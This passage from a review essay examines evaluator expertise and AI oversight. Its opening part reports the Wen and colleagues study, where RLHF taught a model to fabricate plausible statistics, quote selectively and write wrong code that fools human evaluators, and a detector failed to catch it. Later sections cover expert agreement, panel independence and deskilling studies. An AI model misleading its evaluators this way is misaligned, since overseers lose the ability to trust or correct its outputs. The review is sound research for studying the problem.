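| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

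With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than chance. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain this, because their approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points while their overall approval rose by only 6. If the model was right about half the time, they probably approved fewer of its correct answers than before.

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds, up from 540. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people cannot account for the result.

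As a control, the researchers also trained models directly on the answer key. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the faulty rewards. This is good evidence that the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

After RLHF, the reading model supported its wrong answers better. It had already made up evidence before the training, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant, but its later fabrications included plausible statistics. It also quoted the passage selectively, no longer switched from defending one option to defending the other, and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

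The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs could pass all three to five of those tests, including one that passed only 27% of the official tests. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that checks a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on their own model. The detector works almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

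The evaluators' abilities did not change during the study, but with the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59% to 35%. This resembles a model outgrowing its evaluators' skill, except that the model became harder to judge without becoming more capable. Today's models are far larger and could learn subtler ways to win approval, but they can also win more of it by answering correctly.

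The study is weaker evidence about other kinds of lost expertise. A teacher who cannot check a long passage in three minutes could probably do so in an hour, but someone without pharmacological knowledge could not work out whether a dose is safe by rereading for an hour. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, which they list as a limitation. For the programming task, the training reward came from a simulated evaluator that always tested too lightly, as hurried experts also do.

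### Objections and a partial replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found two features of the reading task that the original paper does not mention. During training, the code cut each passage to at most about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code also did not give the reward model any of the passage.

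A model in this position can rarely find the right answer, and the reward model cannot detect whether it has, so training can do little except make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

In their rerun, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

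Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so either the newer model or the reasoning step must have stopped the decline. The full passage made the large gain in accuracy possible.

The rerun covered one of the three settings and included no human evaluators. At 72% accuracy, the model still answered 28% of questions wrong, and the rerun does not show whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. But the rerun does undermine the claim that standard RLHF made the reading model more persuasive but no more accurate.

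The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

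The original team replied on the same page that popular training software commonly cuts off long text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may still have this problem. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. They also stand by their description of the deception as unintended. Their point about cut-off text is weak, because a company that noticed its model was not receiving the relevant text would presumably fix that before training.

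The second point is better, and it matters for the question of expertise. A reward model without the passage reasonably imitates an evaluator who cannot check an answer. But the model in training also lacked the passage, so it imitates a model that does not know the answer. Current models often know more than an evaluator who is out of practice, so they could also win approval by being right. A more relevant experiment would give the passage to the model in training but not to the reward model. Chandna and colleagues changed both models' access together, so their results do not show what would happen in that case.

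Some later work overstates the evidence from the original study. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of how a misspecified reward can push a model towards persuasive falsehoods. That description is too strong for the reading task, where the model usually could not have known the truth.

### Training on users' approval

The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed products, though through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. The best-known case is probably the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. Annotators follow instructions, and those in Wen and colleagues' study earned a bonus for being correct. Users have no such incentive and may click on whichever answer is more pleasant to read.

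Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and others that found a related problem with votes from the public. A reward model learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and the language model trained with it wrote longer answers of lower quality. The researchers could see this fault because a bloated answer is much easier to notice than a false one.

Users' votes do not always produce this result. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task learned from Chatbot Arena votes, which often come from untrained people who spend about a minute on a comparison. When Chandna and colleagues reran this setting and let both models read the passage, accuracy rose to 72%. A reward model trained on general preferences can therefore favour correct answers when it can check them. With a question about methotrexate, no passage in the prompt contains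 the answer, so the reward model has to rely on what it has already learned about the drug and on what the voters rewarded.

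## Studies of agreement among experts and the value of panels

A developer who doubts that the public can judge medical or legal answers can pay experts instead, but experts also disagree. Agreement studies show how consistent experts' judgments are with one another today, but not whether their expertise is declining. They also help estimate how well a panel could catch one member's mistakes, which is relevant to the fourth claim in the chain.

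### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues tested expert agreement in mental health, where a bad answer can contribute to a death. They wrote prompts in which imaginary users described symptoms of varying severity, and collected 360 responses, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists, with four, eight and thirteen years of clinical experience, practised together with the scoring rubric for 90 minutes. Each then rated every response alone, without knowing which model had written it. This produced 1,080 annotations, each with scores from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

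The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. For the average of all three psychiatrists' scores, it ranged from 0.223 to 0.556, which is fair at best.

Jafari and colleagues report the widest disagreement on suicide and self-harm, where psychiatrists' scores deviated by an average of 0.598 and 0.566 points on a five-point scale, but the average was slightly higher for responses to users with hallucinations, at 0.602. It was lowest for responses about ADHD, at 0.461. The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD is small, though probably not due to chance. The psychiatrists disagreed considerably on every topic, and somewhat more where the stakes were highest.

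In interviews afterwards, each expert described a different clinical approach. Expert A first checked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold response as a failure. Expert C stressed cultural context, and wanted the AI to state openly that it was an AI and not a professional because it has so little information about a user's circumstances.

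The psychiatrists' approaches differed most on how clearly a response set out the AI's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4. The average of those two scores is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in a response that is still slightly too directive, a judgment neither psychiatrist had made about those responses.

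Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent but incompatible approaches, and that more practice with the rubric would not remove it. Their evidence is good on the AI's limits and weaker elsewhere. C gave the highest average scores on the two harm factors, where the rubric reserves a 5 for responses with no foreseeable harm or no harmful content. Under the rubric, these scores mean that C saw the least harm, but Jafari and colleagues read them as showing that C saw the most, and treat this as a sign of C's consistent outlook.

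Some of the disagreement also matters less for RLHF than one would expect from the figures. A's average score was 4.19 and C's was 3.64, and the study's version of the intraclass correlation counts such a gap as error. If A and C had compared pairs of responses instead, a constant difference in strictness would not have affected their choices.

The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so the effect of a school of psychiatry cannot be separated from one person's habits. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States. None rated the same response twice, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own ratings. Jafari and colleagues describe their result as proof that such disagreement exists and call for other panels to repeat the test.

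### Physicians and professionals in larger studies

Experts have agreed more often in larger studies, although raw percentages exaggerate the difference. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians decided whether a response met a single written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, most of which had two graders. But they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians marking criteria at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. HealthBench's developers reported agreement of 55% to 75%, which must come from a different measure because it lies below the share of unanimous cases.

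The physicians were about equally strict. Differences between them explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Nobody can separate the two, because no physician graded a case twice. Chance could explain much of it, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

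Physicians who graded cases in their own specialty disagreed about as often as those who graded cases outside it. This is weak evidence that specialist knowledge makes no difference, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI test, covers 44 occupations, from nursing to software development. Professionals compared AI work with a human expert's work on the same task, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie as half agreement with a win or a loss. That equals a kappa of about 0.42 if chance agreement was 50%, and less if chance agreement was higher. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's, so agreement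 may fall as models improve.

Several successors appeared in 2026. In one of them, *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two groups of Chinese physicians on 82,500 yes-or-no decisions about AI answers. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well the groups matched on criteria that were met and on criteria that were not, with 1 as a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 across the medical themes in HealthBench. In one group, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, while all 45 in the other held more senior posts. The comparison cannot show how much of the groups' disagreement came from this difference in experience.

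For HealthBench Professional, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had at least three physicians write and adjudicate the rubrics in three phases. By contrast, the first version of GDPval's follow-up used one AI model for all the judging, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

### How wording and criteria change agreement

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% of cases in which medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. One likely reason is that graders fill in missing information differently. Expert B in the psychiatry study described having to imagine who would receive each response, and suspected that colleagues imagined someone else. Adding the missing details would probably reduce disagreement, but the difference between these types of cases explains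 only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

The same experts can also agree well on one quality and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it offered a new way of seeing the problem, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. Agreement was higher in *FrontierFinance* (2026), where finance professionals used a detailed rubric and their scores had a correlation of 0.986. They rarely disagreed about whether numbers were correct, but disagreed more often about whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain.

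Rubric writers try to produce such agreement by writing criteria that leave little to interpret. *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, requires each criterion to cover one thing and be either true or false. Experts agreed 93.9% of the time that the criteria were valid, though this figure does not measure how often they would agree on the grades. In *RubricsTree* (2026), splitting broad criteria into yes-or-no items raised an AI grader's intraclass correlation with a panel of six health experts from 0.291 to 0.876.

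Better wording could have removed part of the psychiatrists' disagreement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of how people label evaluative language, concludes that guidelines must state whether explicit or implicit content counts. A and C differed on this point. If they had been asked separately whether the response stated that it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional help, they would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the developer could have settled that question openly.

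However, specific criteria can miss what makes an answer good. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed an AI to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then had 51 practising lawyers assess the answers. Lawyers who compared two answers directly chose the higher-quality one 66.9% of the time. When lawyers used rubrics written by legal experts, the higher-quality answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, and each evaluation took more than twice as long. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

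The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote some of the weaker ones to be longer than the better ones. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would have chosen correctly about 56% of the time. Preferring longer answers is not necessarily a bias, since a longer legal answer may be more thorough. But each lawyer agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time, and a shared preference for long answers would produce some of that agreement whether or not the preference was justified.

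### How a panel reaches a judgement

A well-run panel begins with independent judgements, because members who hear a confident colleague first may defer to that colleague. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal answers, three experts worked on each question in separate rounds. Each expert earned between $44 and $74 per question, so the panel cost roughly $130 to $220 per question.

The panel members can then discuss their differences. Discussion is useful when one of them has noticed something the others can check, such as a wrong dose. It also raises agreement when people give in to avoid conflict, so researchers should measure agreement beforehand. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of a language model's errors, the two annotators agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68, before they reconciled their labels.

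If discussion doesn't resolve a disagreement, an adjudicator can decide, or another panel member can break the tie. About 94% of HealthBench's cases had exactly two graders, so most of its disagreements had no majority. In *RAVEL* (2026), a test of AI writing, the five experts who agreed most with their colleagues rechecked every annotation. Choosing adjudicators this way excludes careless raters, but it could also exclude a lone expert who is right.

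Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can settle disagreements like those among their psychiatrists, because there is no correct answer for discussion to uncover. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers recommend measuring agreement separately for each quality being rated and averaging the ratings only where agreement is adequate. For the other qualities, experts would state their clinical approach in advance and the developer would keep their ratings separate. Where experts disagree strongly, the AI could also behave more cautiously or the case could go to a person.

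This advice is sensible for questions of value, but if two pharmacists disagree about a dose, the developer should look up the correct one. When the dispute is over whether an AI must always disclaim professional status, averaging hides a policy decision that the developer should make deliberately.

Developers can save money by convening panels only for difficult items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text classification, found that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts on which several AI models disagreed. Disagreement between models is therefore a cheap way to find contested items, but it misses errors that all the models share.

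Experts who work independently can still make the same mistakes. OpenAI had three expert software engineers independently review each of 1,699 programming problems, and kept 500 for a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* acknowledges that flaws remained, including tests that were too narrow or too wide.

### How many independent judges a panel contains

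The value of extra members depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose a panel has n equally accurate judges, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of their scores is then as precise as the average from this many fully independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent judges has an error variance of v/n. When the judges' errors have correlation r, the variance falls only to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because averaging does not cancel the error they share. The effective number is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance.

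| Correlation of errors (r) | 3 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If five judges' errors correlate at r = 0.5, the panel is equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/r, which is 2 in this case. Replacing one of five similar experts with someone who makes different mistakes may therefore improve the panel more than adding fifteen more similar experts.

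The correlation r is between the judges' errors. Two excellent pharmacists will give almost identical ratings because both are nearly always right, so their agreement is no reason to doubt them as a panel. A developer cannot estimate r from agreement figures alone and needs items with known answers. For the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers, r has no clear meaning because no answer is correct.

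### When experts rely on the same tools

Experts who consult the same AI may come to share its errors, which would make them agree more often but make the panel less useful. Suppose five pharmacists each judge 80% of doses correctly, and the correlation between any two pharmacists' errors (r) is 0.1. Any two of them agree on about 71% of doses, and the panel is equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges. If a shared AI tool raises r to 0.5 while each pharmacist's accuracy stays at 80%, agreement rises to 84%, but the panel is equivalent to only 1.7 independent judges. The chance that two given pharmacists both misjudge the same dose rises from 5.6% to 12%.

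Many experts already use the same AI tools. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used the AI system OpenEvidence for clinical queries. None of the agreement studies above measured whether sharing tools makes experts' errors more alike over time.

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues offers some indirect evidence, because its physicians answered each question before and after seeing an AI's answer. Its counts can be used to estimate how much of the correlation between two physicians' errors came from whether the AI was right. That part rose from about 0.02 before they saw the AI's answer to 0.24 after. If it were the only source of correlation, a panel of five would have been equivalent to about 4.6 independent judges before and 2.6 after.

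The physicians also became more accurate, so the panel would have gained overall. If five of them voted and their errors were otherwise independent, their majority would have improved from about 88% correct to 99% on questions that the AI got right, but fallen from about 54% to 22% on questions that it got wrong. These figures are rough because the AI was wrong on only an eighth of the questions. They also describe the immediate effect of seeing an answer, and years of reliance on the same tool might have a larger or smaller effect.

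Agreement among similar evaluators can be misleading. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), AI models judged whether later astronomy papers had resolved earlier research questions. The models' kappa with one another was about 0.6, but the main AI judge's kappa with a professional annotation team was only 0.26. A human non-expert agreed with the team slightly less than the main AI judge did, so the task's vague wording probably contributed to the low agreement.

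A panel can partly protect itself by having members record their judgements before consulting any AI, and by recruiting people who trained in different places and use different tools. Recording judgements first prevents the immediate effect that the dermatologists showed, but it would not help if years of using the same software had already left every member with the same gap in knowledge.

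## Clinical, workplace and laboratory studies of skill loss

A shared tool can leave a whole panel with the same gap in knowledge only if relying on it makes people lose skills or keeps them from learning. The argument that declining expertise leads to a worse model starts with the claim that this happens. The most discussed evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel.

### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

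During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It resembles an evaluator's error detection rate, but nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the rate can change with the mix of patients as well as with the doctor's skill.

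*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, 1,443 in total.

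| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop that chance alone is unlikely to explain. It fell at all four centres. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

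Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 8 to 39 years of experience, with an average of 27.6. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in another journal, reports that the decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but the study included no beginners and did not compare doctors by experience.

### Why the fall may not be lost skill

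A before-and-after comparison cannot separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If adenomas were less common among the new patients, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

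Either a loss of skill or a change in patients could explain the result for days with the tool on. Budzyń and colleagues think the AI made up for part of the doctors' decline, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefit because their unassisted doctors had already become worse. But a change in patients would also lower the rate on days both with and without the tool. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed similar centres that did not get the tool that winter.

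In an independent appraisal in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Doctors who hurried would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Zhou also finds it unclear whether the examination date decided every patient's group in the second period.

Detection fell more among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%, so five people account for about two thirds of the overall fall. It also fell most at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues say this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain the larger falls at those two centres, but it explains a fall in the average of all four less well.

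*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another objection, that neither adenomas per examination nor advanced adenomas per examination fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about 20% that almost matches the proportional fall in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

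Even if the doctors did miss more adenomas, they may not have lost the ability to recognise them. They had used the tool for only about three months, on roughly half of their examinations, after decades of working without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on AI may put less effort into watching for growths and more into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Inattention lets errors through just as lost knowledge does, but people can probably correct it much faster. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

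### Colonoscopy studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed an AI tool in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched similar patients, which left 4,712, half of them examined with AI. They tracked detection with a running total that rises when results are above expectations and falls when they are below.

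Adenoma detection in examinations without AI did not decline over time. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool was introduced improved even in examinations without it. Detection by doctors who had started below 25% did not change.

The research team included developers of the tool, and the study excluded novices. It also has the reverse of the Polish study's weakness, because doctors may improve with three years of experience, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter on the study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the group without AI. It attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, and the group without AI had more than twice as many, so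 the matching may have left real differences between the patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial covered 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

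| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study (odds ratio 0.69), though the two studies counted different growths.

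Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two results could both be right. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any effect may have worn off. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the tool, and people who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order, so experience gained along the way could have hidden a small loss. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

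Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI detection later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. But the study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

The colonoscopy evidence suggests that a large, lasting loss of skill within a few months is unlikely. It doesn't rule out a temporary loss of vigilance, and it provides little information about effects over a decade. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

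### When the software goes away

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm where accountants had left part of their work to software for years. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found that they no longer had the skills to do that work properly. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was in use.

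The accounting case is closer than the Polish study to the deskilling that matters for evaluators, because the accountants had lost understanding and not just attention. But it covers only one firm, and the researchers reconstructed the loss afterwards. They had no test of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived, so they cannot say how much skill the accountants lost or how quickly. The case is most useful as a warning against asking people whether their skills have declined.

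### People who learn with AI

The evidence on newcomers is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. In January 2026, Anthropic published a trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

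The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI, although Anthropic and others describe it as 17%. The engineers who had used AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that may be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. An evaluator of AI-written code needs this skill more than any other. Anthropic's researchers think that the engineers without AI learned it by making more mistakes and having to fix them. The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

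| Way of using AI | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the code to AI | 4 | 39% |
| Began by asking AI a question or two, then left all the code to it | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% |

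The 12 engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. However, the groups are very small, and because the engineers chose how to use AI, the more skilled ones may have asked better questions.

The trial tested people minutes after they had spent about half an hour learning, so it is evidence only of a short-term failure to acquire a skill. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites Anthropic's research as evidence of "measurable skill atrophy" among novice developers, but nobody in the trial had known Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose.

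*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of AI help. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work, nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a plain chatbot, with an AI tutor that used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, or with textbooks and other traditional resources.

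*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such trials, describes one in which students practised with a plain chatbot, a guided AI tutor or a textbook, then took an exam without AI. Compared with the textbook group, students with the plain chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in the exam. Students with the guided tutor did 127% better during practice and showed no detectable deficit in the exam. Performance with AI was a poor guide to what the students had learned, and an evaluator's accuracy while using AI may be an equally poor guide to their own skill.

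Other trials in Fan's review had mixed results. In one set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In another trial, students with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than other students on a surprise test 45 days later, so the harm can last for weeks. But in a trial with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

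*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked a simulated AI for help more often when help was easy to get, and those who asked for help did worse on the puzzles after the researchers removed the AI. People's later skill was more closely related to how much independent reasoning they kept doing than to how often they asked for help.

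AI can probably keep beginners from learning when it does their thinking for them, but how often this happens in ordinary study and work is much less certain. Fan cites records of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform where, after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, which suggests they were handing in AI's answers. But much else changed for students in those years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of elite skill formation, found a shift in how newer cohorts practise that is consistent with AI use, but acknowledges that its data cannot show that AI caused the shift.

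### The paradox of supervision

Losing a skill matters less if nobody needs it any more, and software engineers disagree about whether people still need to know how to write code. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work and had to supervise most of the rest.

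Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that may fade with overuse of Claude. One engineer worried less about losing the ability to write code alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Another described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of mistake that only someone with experience would recognise.

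The engineers also described how the loss might happen. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but learns how the whole system works in the process. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer never reads the rest. One senior engineer was not very worried about this, having learned "the hard way" what a correct answer looks like, but thought a junior engineer would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

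Other engineers rejected the worry. One said that AI still required careful thought and had sped up their learning. Another admitted to losing skills but expected them to come back if needed. A third objected that "getting rusty" assumes coding will one day return to how it was before AI, which this engineer did not expect. Programmers have given up skills before without much harm. Most, for example, no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, because their programming languages do it for them.

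The comparison with memory management works well for producing software but is less convincing for evaluation. Programmers could forget about memory because the languages handled it reliably. People supervise Claude because it still makes mistakes, so an engineer can safely give up the skill of checking its code only when something else can check it. The engineer who expects lost skills to return may be right, but would first have to notice that they were needed, which the accountants failed to do.

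The survey recorded engineers' opinions and did not test their skills. The answers were not anonymous, the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. They were using the models available in August 2025, which are much less capable than today's.

### Fewer junior jobs and less skilled juniors

Expertise can also decline because fewer people enter a profession, even if those who enter learn as much as before. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records and, in the first version of their paper (2025), reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment fell at companies that adopted AI relative to companies that did not, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather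 than dismissing more. Fan cites both as early evidence for the economic models in which automating beginners' tasks cuts off the supply of experts.

Neither study tested anyone's skill. Companies that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring, and many technology companies had hired unusually large numbers of people just before the decline began. Even if AI caused the whole decline, a company that hires fewer juniors might choose better ones and train them more carefully. Hiring could also recover completely while new employees learn less than their predecessors did.

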